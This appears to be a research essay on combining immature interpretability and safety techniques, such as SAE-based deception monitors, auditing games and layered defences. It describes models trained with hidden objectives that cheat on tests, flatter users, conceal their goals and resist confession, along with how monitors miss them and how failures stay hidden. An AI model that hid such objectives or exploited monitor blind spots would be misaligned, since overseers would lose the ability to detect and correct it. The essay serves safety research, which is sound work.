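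The post already addresses some of this. It warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy task, such as by building a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. It allows for projects driven by curiosity, but suggests spending no more than about two weeks on one before looking for a task to validate the findings. It also argues that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if researchers think they know why a model deceives, they should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception.

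That last reply is good, because a safety team would have little use for an explanation that predicts nothing. The two-week limit is harder to defend against the critics, because some ideas take years to yield a prediction. The two sides disagree less about the tasks than they seem to. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and recommends building a dataset when the target is already clear. The tests with named concepts therefore don't show how well SAEs do at discovery, which is what people most want them for.

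### When nobody knows what to look for

An auditing game comes closer to that work. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that rewards it in training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

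That result counts against the idea that combining immature techniques is hopeless. But four teams and one model are a small sample, and the number of successful teams doesn't show how much any one tool contributed. DeepMind's team lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks where SAEs have proved useful, but measuring an SAE's contribution would require comparing teams that had it with similar teams that did not.

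Earlier, in 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported that several interpretability tools together were better than single ones at finding flaws that researchers had planted. People used those tools side by side, so one tool could reveal a flaw that another had missed. The company's labeller, by contrast, can only describe the features that the SAE has formed. Casper's result therefore supports using several tools, but it isn't evidence that a long chain of them will work.

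Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

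With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many text fragments for the target to continue, without the usual conversation format. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to try many inputs at once. None of the three examines the target's internals. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

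The SAE tool was a chain much like the company's. It recorded the model's activity on 50 prompts and listed the most active features by their labels. A language model removed features that concerned only grammar or formatting, then scored each place in the text so that the researchers could discard places where the active features had no common theme. The agent read what remained, but this helped it little on any type of model across the whole benchmark.

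The SAE helped a lot in one case. Some models were trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of them, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. So the chain can work, at least when the features are clearly related to the behaviour. But with two of the tools that don't use the model's internals, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

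In another case the SAE provided a strong clue, but the agent didn't follow it up. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of loss the "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool's output can contain good evidence when researchers assess it separately, yet make no difference to the investigation.

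Adding a tool sometimes made the agent less successful. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated system that tests models in many scenarios, and the agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It became much better at finding models that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri.

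Misleading tools could lower the agent's chance of success even though it was free to ignore them, because they used up some of its limited budget of words. The worst tool, which steered the model towards honesty, often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Its success rate with this tool was 22.3%. This resembles Charlie Steiner's worry that combined parts can damage one another. Multiplying the reliability of separate tools doesn't account for this effect.

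The benchmark could overstate or understate how well interpretability tools work. The researchers implanted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a flaw that develops by itself, and that should favour the tools. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence. On the models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against confession, no tool raised success by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it. A company that tested its method only on easier models would overestimate how well it works.

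### Explanations that may be invented

One response to weak labels is to remove the separate labelling stage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that does this with two language models. The first receives the target model's activity at one word and writes a short explanation of it. The second tries to rebuild the activity from the explanation alone. Training adjusts both models together to minimise the squared reconstruction error, as it does for the two halves of an SAE. The explanations are therefore trained to contain enough information to recover the activity they describe, which nobody checks for the labels in an SAE pipeline.

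After training, the rebuilt activity explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the original. On its own, this is weak evidence that the explanations are true, since some SAEs rebuilt artificial data about as well without finding its true features. The training goal also doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries, then penalising the model that writes the explanation for drifting too far from that style.

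The explanations contain some made-up details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text. More training on the overall score improved the reconstruction but left that rate roughly flat. Broad claims about a passage's theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

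All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text. A safety team would be more interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, and there is nothing to check those claims against. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that repeated themes need independent confirmation before anyone treats them as audit findings. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raised the same worry about models that put activity into words.

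Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the point and use the explanations mainly to suggest hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found questions translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. An invented explanation would probably have led them to look in the wrong place, but the search would have exposed it.

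They also tested explanations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the model's activity from both the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model's actual activity. The model switched to "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time, which is some evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using.

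Claims that a model privately suspects it is being tested are harder to check. Such suspicions appeared in the explanations more often during safety tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, they appeared in two, and both were conversations about designing tests. This pattern is what one would expect if the method detects suspicion, but it might also partly reflect how test-like the text is, since the same words shape both the model's beliefs and the explanation.

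Anthropic has also tried the method on a complete investigation, using the model with the hidden objective from the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with these explanations found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without access to the data that had caused it. For a safety team, this test is better evidence than the reconstruction score, because it measures whether an investigator reaches the right answer despite the invented claims in the explanations. But it covered only one model, whose flaw was implanted, and the method's developers ran it. *AuditBench* included a related tool that answers questions about a model's activity in plain language. That tool was among the best of those that examine a model's internals, but it did worse overall than giving the model many fragments of text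 to complete.

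## Why a failure in a combined method is hard to trace

The SAE tool in *AuditBench* helped the investigating agent very little, but the low success rate alone didn't show whether the problem lay in the features, the labels or the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues had to examine the tool's output separately to learn more. So when developers combine immature techniques, the method is more likely to fail, and they learn less from the failure than they would if a single technique had failed.

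### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher working around 1900, described the general difficulty. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and other laws of physics. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the physicist can't tell which from the experiment.

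Duhem's example was a test of whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and an experiment by Léon Foucault indicated the opposite. Duhem argued that the result counted against the particle theory only as a whole, including its assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. A physicist could have changed those assumptions and still held that light consists of particles.

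The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* contrasts two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. This led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and nobody explained the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein's general relativity. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

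If the company's monitor misses a model trained to deceive, the fault could be in any stage or any handover between stages. An assumption behind the test could also be wrong, such as that the training worked or that the model deceived someone in the test conversations.

### Dividing the blame

Suppose a chain has three independent stages. Stage A works 90% of the time, and stages B and C each work 70% of the time. The chain works 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44% of the time and fails the other 56%. Since one broken stage is enough to make the chain fail, the chance that a particular stage is broken, given a failure, is:

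P(stage *i* broken, given that the chain failed) = (1 − pᵢ) / P(chain fails)

This gives 0.10 / 0.56 = 0.18 for A, and 0.30 / 0.56 = 0.54 for both B and C. (These add up to more than 1 because more than one stage can be broken at once.) If the team had used B alone, a failure would have proved that B was broken. In the chain, a failure only raises the chance that B is broken from 30% to 54%, and C is just as likely to be broken.

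A failure is even less informative in a longer chain. If ten stages each work 70% of the time, the chain fails 97% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that any particular stage is broken only from 30% to 31%.

The team can also misjudge a repair. Suppose B is broken and the team fixes it completely. The chain will still fail 37% of the time, because A or C is broken too, and the team may conclude that the repair didn't work or that B was never the problem.

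Running the same pipeline more times doesn't show which stage is failing. After 1,000 runs the team would know quite precisely that the pipeline works 44% of the time, but many combinations of stage reliabilities multiply to 44%, including one stage at 44% and two perfect ones.

The calculation above is a simple version of the usual Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem, which starts with the probability that each assumption is false and updates it after a failed prediction. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard version begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and it proposes a different one. The Bayesian answer is also hard to apply to immature techniques, because nobody has measured the starting probabilities. If C actually works 95% of the time, then after a failure there is a 75% chance that B is broken and only a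 12% chance that C is. A team that assumed B and C each work 70% of the time would waste a lot of effort on C.

### When nothing looks wrong

If a method can succeed only when every stage works, a success shows that every stage worked. Most real pipelines are less strict, and errors in different stages can cancel out, so the method can succeed even when some stages fail. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* makes the same point about experiments, where a prediction may come true because of a false background assumption rather than because the theory is right.

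*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the things it recognises in the picture. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the list into 500 possible captions, and a ranker picks the best. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, so with "computer" removed from the list, it produced a caption about a person.

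The company's monitor could have a similar problem. If its deception feature is too weak and the team has set the alarm threshold too low, the two mistakes may cancel out, and the monitor may score well on the test models. A better SAE would then cause many false alarms, and the team might blame the new SAE instead of the threshold.

Silent failures are even harder to trace, because a report of "nothing found" gives nobody a reason to look for a fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor can detect deception and a 10% chance that the model is deceptive. After a clean result, the chance that the monitor works falls slightly, to 47%, because a working monitor would sometimes have raised the alarm. A team that gains confidence in its monitor with each clean result is therefore making a mistake, unless it has other evidence that there was nothing to find.

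### Testing stages and reading the record

A stage often behaves differently in a pipeline than when tested alone, so separate tests may not show which stage caused a failure. In the example, three such tests would distinguish A, B and C provided that each stage behaved the same way in both settings. Nushi and colleagues describe a caption that mentioned a blender where there was none. The detector had output the word with a fairly low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the ranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Each stage made the previous one's mistake a little worse, so no stage alone caused the error.

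Someone can also read the intermediate outputs and look for the mistake, as the experts using *DECODE* did when they sorted bad labels by whether the SAE or the labeller was at fault. Researchers have tried to automate this for systems in which several language models share a task, such as a planner, a searcher and a programmer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave language models the transcripts of failed runs and asked them to find the earliest step that caused the failure. On transcripts averaging nine steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the right step 52% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the best model, Opus 4.8, found it 39% of the time, compared with roughly 3% for random guessing.

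Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have included only 28 long transcripts, so small differences between models mean little. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying the step responsible for a failure than the agent responsible.

Better ways to read the transcripts may help. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of small models as they processed the transcripts. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, compared with 14% for the best method of prompting the model. But the probe needed training on failures whose causes people had already labelled, and all the transcripts were in plain language, unlike the activity that an SAE receives.

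A failure sometimes has no single cause. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. In the three-stage example, 24% of failures involve at least two broken stages, and fixing only one stage leaves the chain broken.

### Planting a known answer

A team can test a method end to end on a planted flaw, as in the auditing games, instead of waiting for a real failure. The opposite test is to run the method on a system known to contain nothing of interest.

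That test has a famous precedent in brain research. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the idea with a language model whose weights were random. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, both a simple correlation analysis and a probe seemed to find information about whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the false correlations, but the paper warns of harder cases in which a result is well above chance but no better than a random network's.

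The company should run both tests because each reveals an error the other would miss. A monitor that never raises an alarm would score perfectly on the random model, and one that always does would catch every deceptive model.

To find which stage failed, the researchers would also need to know the correct intermediate outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks whether the field could develop shared "model organisms", models that researchers understand well enough to test unproven methods on. If researchers knew the true features of such a model, they could check the SAE and the labeller separately.

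### Substituting a perfect stage

When people can produce a stage's correct output themselves, they can put it into the pipeline and see how much the final result improves. In the three-stage example, a perfect substitute for A would raise the success rate from 44% to 49%, and one for B or C would raise it to 63%. This works even if the stages can't run separately, and it measures how much a repair would help, which is what the team most wants to know.

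Nushi and colleagues did this with the caption system, which produced a satisfactory caption for only 58% of 1,000 photographs. They paid people online to correct the detector's list, remove ungrammatical or nonsensical captions, or choose the best of the ranker's top ten. The improvements were 18% for the detector, 3% for the language model and 27% for the ranker. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker, so without the experiment they would probably have worked on the wrong stage.

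Correcting one stage at a time can also mislead. If two stages depend closely on each other, fixing only one may achieve little, even if fixing both would achieve a lot, so Nushi and colleagues recommend testing combinations of fixes. The method also requires that people can read and correct what one stage passes to the next, so the company could use it on its feature labels but not on its SAE.

A team without a perfect substitute can still learn something from imperfect ones. In *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019) studied image classification pipelines with several possible algorithms for each stage. They tried each algorithm in turn at one stage, optimised everything else, and averaged the resulting errors. The difference between that average and the error of the best pipeline shows how much the choice at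 that stage matters. The company could similarly swap in SAEs trained from different random seeds. If the monitor's catch rate changed a lot, the SAE would be worth investigating. An unchanged catch rate wouldn't rule out the SAE as the cause, because all the versions could be missing the same feature.

### Ablation and Rainbow

Ablation removes a part of the method, whereas substitution improves it. A well-known example comes from *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), which added six improvements to DQN, an earlier program that learns to play Atari video games by trial and error. On a scale where random play scores 0% and an expert human scores 100%, DQN's median score across 57 games was 79%. The best version with only some of the improvements reached 164%, and the full combination, also called Rainbow, reached 223%.

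To see what each improvement contributed, Hessel and colleagues trained six more versions, each missing one improvement. Prioritized replay and multi-step learning mattered most. Prioritized replay makes the program practise more on past moves it still has something to learn from, and multi-step learning takes account of the rewards from several moves at once. Distributional learning, which predicts the range of possible rewards rather than just their average, came next. Its effect appeared only after 40 million frames of play, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. Removing the "dueling" network design made no significant difference overall, though the design seemed to help on some games and hurt on others.

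Removing double Q-learning also made little difference, likely because of another part of Rainbow. Double Q-learning is meant to stop the program overestimating future rewards. But Rainbow's distributional part could only represent total rewards between −10 and +10, and the true totals were often higher, so the program underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues guessed that this limit was already counteracting the overestimation. If so, double Q-learning could matter much more in a version with a wider range, which this ablation could not show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that later researchers who revisited Rainbow argued that smaller sets of games can reveal different interactions between its parts.

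Ablation is easiest when the program still runs without the missing part, as Rainbow could without any one of its improvements. The company's monitor would have nothing to label without its SAE, so the team would have to replace the SAE rather than just remove it. Ablation can also mislead researchers. When they disable part of a neural network, another part sometimes takes over and the network's behaviour doesn't change, so they could wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

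### Factorial designs

A factorial design tests every combination of parts. Suppose the company has added a larger SAE, a second labeller and a human reader to its monitor, and tests it on 100 models trained to deceive. The results might look like this:

| Additions in use | Deceptive models caught | Included when removing one at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | Yes |
| Second labeller and reader | 60 | Yes |
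| Larger SAE and reader | 60 | Yes |
| Larger SAE and second labeller | 45 | Yes |
| Larger SAE only | 45 | No |
| Second labeller only | 45 | No |
| Reader only | 35 | No |
| None | 20 | No |

Removing one part at a time takes four runs. In those runs, the larger SAE and the second labeller each look useless, because the monitor still catches 60 models when only one of them is removed. A team that dropped both to save money would catch only 35. The eight runs of the full design show that the two parts interact. The larger SAE adds 25 models when the second labeller is absent and none when it is present. The full design also uses all eight runs to estimate each part's average effect, which reduces the influence of chance.

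Each added part doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination. Rainbow's six improvements have 64 possible combinations. A full training run took about ten days on one graphics processor. With one run per game, the seven versions that Hessel and colleagues compared would need about 11 years of processor time, and all 64 would need about 100 years. Researchers can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but then they can't tell some interactions apart from other effects.

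Another option is to choose each new run to test the currently suspected cause. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) illustrates this with three runs of a classifier. Two runs with different algorithms scored 0.9 and 0.8, and one with an algorithm called gradient boosting scored 0.2. Gradient boosting seemed to be the cause, but that run had also used a newer version of the software library. In further runs, gradient boosting scored 0.7 with the old version, while the other two algorithms scored 0.3 and 0.1 with the new one, so the fault was in the library. The method could find this cause only because the log recorded the library version, and it would have missed any cause that nobody had recorded.

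### When nobody knows the right answer

Ablation, substitution and factorial designs all depend on a score for the final result. Rainbow was scored by the points in each game, and people could check the caption system's output against the photograph. A company examining a new model for hidden intentions has no such score, because it doesn't know whether the model has any. If it removes a part of the monitor and the monitor still raises no alarm, the part may be useless, or there may have been nothing to find. Nor can anyone replace the monitor's final judgement with a perfect judgement of what the model intends.

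The company can still test some stages alone, for example by checking labels against fresh passages. It can also run all of these experiments on models with planted flaws, but the diagnosis then depends on the assumption that a planted intention looks similar, inside the model, to one that developed on its own. That assumption is another hypothesis in Duhem's group, and the company can't check it without a confirmed example of an intention that wasn't planted.

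*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests a partial solution. It proposes that when nobody knows what to test for, unlike when debugging against a known objective, researchers should use what they find inside a model to predict how it will fail. If the monitor's features suggested that a model would mislead users about refunds, the team could set up such conversations and see whether it did. A correct prediction would be real evidence, though not proof, that the explanation behind it was right. But if the monitor had missed the intention altogether, the team would have no basis for a prediction.

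## When combining methods lowers the risk

A team that can't work out why its monitor misses some deceptive models can still add a second monitor and hope that it catches them. If either alarm is enough to stop a release, the two monitors are layers. Suppose each one misses 10 deceptive models out of 100. Two independent stages with that failure rate would make a chain that fails on 19 models out of 100. Two independent layers both fail on only one, because here the chances of failure multiply:

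P(all layers fail) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The compounding-failure argument applies only when a method needs all of its techniques to work. When one working technique is enough, combining several can lower the risk of failure. As long as the techniques don't interfere with each other, the combination is at least as reliable as the best of them.

How much more reliable two monitors are than one depends on how many models both miss. If both miss the same 10 models, the pair misses those 10 and the second monitor adds nothing. If they never miss the same model, the pair misses none.

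The company therefore needs to know how many of the deceptive models missed by the first monitor the second one catches, and the second monitor's overall score can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the second monitor also misses 10% of all deceptive models, but 60% of those that the first one misses. Together, the two miss 6% of deceptive models. If the second monitor were instead a cruder one that missed 30% of deceptive models, independently of the first, the two would miss only 3%.

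### Shared failures

Engineers who design backup equipment often use the beta-factor model to estimate overlap. It divides each part's failures into two kinds. A fraction β come from causes that disable every part at once, and the rest strike each part independently. For *n* layers that each fail with probability *q*:

P(all layers fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If two monitors each miss 10% of deceptive models and a fifth of those misses come from shared failures, the pair misses about 0.02 + 0.08² = 2.6%. The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers models that both monitors miss by chance. The combined miss rate is much lower than one monitor's 10%, but more than twice the 1% for two independent monitors.

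Adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. A third lowers the figure to 2.05%, and no number of them can lower it below 2%, because they all miss the same 2% of models for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. If a fifth of the failures are shared, all ten fail together 2% of the time, so a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be safer than all ten combined.

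With two monitors, halving the shared fraction lowers the miss rate to 1.8%, a bigger reduction than a third monitor would bring. If both monitors rely on the same test conversations, for example, the team could write a separate set for one of them.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past breakdowns, but AI safety teams have no comparable records. The company could run both monitors on 100 models trained to deceive and count the models that get past both. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the result would be consistent with both the 1% expected from independent monitors and the 2.6% in the example. The β model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every monitor, when a real one might disable only two out of three.

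Layers can also fail together because the techniques are all worse than people hoped. Take the two new techniques from earlier, each equally likely to be poor (working 50% of the time) or good (90%). If their qualities are unrelated, both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they are either both poor or both good, both fail 25% of the time when they are poor and 1% when they are good, which averages 13%. Dependence therefore makes the layers less reliable, although it made the chain more reliable. With five layers, it raises the chance that all fail from 0.24% to 1.6%.

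### The price in false alarms

If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest models, independently of the other, the pair flags 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95²). For false alarms, the pair is a chain, because an honest model gets through only if both monitors stay quiet. The team can choose a different rule for raising the alarm, with these results if the monitors' errors are independent:

| Rule | Deceptive models missed | Honest models flagged |
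|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% |
| Two monitors, either is enough | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two monitors, both must agree | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three monitors, two must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring both alarms makes the layers a chain again, because deception goes uncaught if either monitor misses it. The two-out-of-three rule misses less deception and raises fewer false alarms than a single monitor, but the company has to build and run three monitors.

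Suppose the company tests 1,000 models, of which ten are deceptive. One monitor catches nine of them and flags about 50 honest models. If an alarm from either monitor is enough to flag a model, adding a second monitor catches about one more deceptive model and flags 47 more honest ones. A company that releases a few models a year could investigate every alarm, so it should probably add the second monitor. If the monitors instead checked millions of conversations a day and flagged about a tenth of them, nobody could read them all. People who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously, in which case the second monitor could make the company less safe.

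### Chains inside layers

Many real designs combine the two arrangements. The table shows some examples, assuming each part works 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Works |
|---|---|
| One chain of three stages | 51% |
| Two three-stage chains that share a first stage | 70% |
| Two separate three-stage chains | 76% |
| One validated method | 80% |
| One chain of three stages, each with a backup | 88% |
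| One three-stage chain beside the validated method | 90% |

Two separate chains both fail 0.488² = 24% of the time, so at least one works 76% of the time. The validated method does slightly better with one part instead of six. Adding a third separate chain would raise the chance that at least one works to 88%, which is higher than the validated method's success rate.

Adding a second chain helps less when it shares a stage with the first. If two labellers work on features from the same SAE, both fail whenever the SAE has no feature for deception. However many labellers the company adds, its chance of success can't exceed the 80% chance that the SAE has such a feature.

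Giving each stage its own backup uses the same six parts as running two separate chains, but works 12 percentage points more often because a failure in one stage no longer disables the rest of its chain. However, the next stage must be able to use the right output without knowing which one is right. For example, a labeller can describe the features of two SAEs, but whoever selects the labels then has twice as many to read.

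The best arrangement in the table uses the immature chain alongside the validated method. The company can therefore also judge its monitor by how much it adds to an existing probe. Replacing a probe that catches 80% of deceptive models with a monitor that catches 17% would leave most of them undetected, but using both would raise the total to 83% if the monitor's misses were independent of the probe's. The company would then have to decide whether three percentage points are worth the extra work and false alarms.

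### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Safety engineers call a reliance on several layers "defence in depth", and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to it in describing their approach to safety. Dung and Mai first released their analysis as a preprint in 2025 to examine whether the layers that AI developers might use would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design:

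- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than its supervisor.
- AI debate has two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
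- Representation engineering finds directions in a model's activity that stand for concepts such as honesty, then changes the activity along them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They then listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

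- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance that safety requires.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to share human goals early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people relying on them.
- Spillover: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
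- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a model that learned good behaviour in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

For each of the 49 combinations, Dung and Mai argued from the technique's design and the published research whether the condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure. For example, RLHF is vulnerable to high capability because people can't rate claims that they are unable to check. It isn't vulnerable to collusion between AIs because its ratings come from people. "Yes" in this table means that the technique is vulnerable:

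| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
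| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In total, 27 combinations are vulnerabilities, 19 are not and three are unclear. The first three techniques are the cheapest, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong training to RLHF covers none of RLHF's five vulnerabilities. Adding representation engineering as well covers three of them but leaves deception and generalization uncovered. Dung and Mai also cite some experimental evidence for this kind of overlap. Hubinger and colleagues showed that RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training could together fail to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

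Dung and Mai are most hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. The only condition that defeats both is dangerous generalization, which also defeats every other technique except Scientist AI. They recommend research on whether the two are compatible, because debate assumes that a system learns its abilities and good behaviour in the same process, whereas companies now teach most abilities first. They would also often prioritize a less reliable technique if it fails differently from the others, for the same reason that the monitor that missed 30% was the better partner in the earlier example.

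According to the table, Scientist AI and representation engineering have no vulnerability in common. But the costs in the table add up when techniques are combined. A technique that resists deception can cover for one that doesn't, whereas a developer who uses both still bears the full cost of each. Dung and Mai expect that a Scientist AI would be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies would have strong reasons not to build one. They suggest that publicly funded projects might.

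Dung and Mai's written analysis is harsher than their table in three places. They count high capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table leaves unclear, and they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which the table rules out. Changing the table to match would bring the total to 30 vulnerabilities and give iterated amplification four instead of two, which weakens their case that it is one of the two most promising techniques on paper.

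Two techniques may both be weak against deception and still miss different deceptive models, so a shared vulnerability doesn't always mean a shared failure. The marks don't give probabilities, so nobody can calculate β from them. Dung and Mai also chose conditions because they might affect many techniques. A longer list with more specialised conditions, such as judges finding falsehoods easier to believe than truths, would show less overlap. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. It leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because both work so differently from the techniques it covers.

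### The dispute over hodge-podge alignment

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to this overlap, but people had already argued about it in the comments on Nardo's post on "hodge-podge alignment", the proposal to give an advanced AI every half-finished safeguard at once. Nardo thought researchers might be confident that one of their 20 best techniques works without knowing which. Or every technique might be unreliable, but at least one of the 20 would probably work. If each independently has only a 10% chance of stopping a disaster, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. Nardo also hoped, less confidently, that some techniques that fail alone would succeed in combination.

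John Wentworth objects that most ideas fail in roughly the same cases, which would mean that β is close to 1 where it matters most. If β were exactly 1, the 88% would fall back to 10%. He referred readers to the "core problems" in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill people. Judging by Dung and Mai's analysis, he seems right about the three cheap techniques and about dangerous generalization, but the other four techniques have quite different weaknesses.

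DragonGod, the commenter who conjectured about "well constructed" combinations, replied to Wentworth that such a combination should have all the safety guarantees of each of its parts. DragonGod added that people could include any strategy that worked, so if no combination works, no strategy does.

The reply is partly right about the company's two monitors. If an alarm from either one is enough, the pair catches every deceptive model that one of them would have caught alone. But if each monitor is guaranteed to flag at most 5% of honest models, the pair can still flag nearly 10%, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. DragonGod could answer that false alarms affect usefulness and not safety, but this would be hard to defend once people started ignoring the alarms.

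Even the first guarantee holds only if the parts don't interfere with each other. *AuditBench* found that extra tools sometimes made the investigating agent less successful. Nardo also expected exceptions. If people add one tool for reading an AI's internal state and another for changing it, the AI might use both to modify itself. The commenter Dalcy doubted that anyone could rule out such interactions for techniques that researchers have described only informally. If "well constructed" means that no part undermines another, DragonGod's claim is true almost by definition.

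Nardo modeled the project on cryptography, where designers state exactly what each component does and then prove what follows from combining them. An immature technique has no such guarantee, even on its own.

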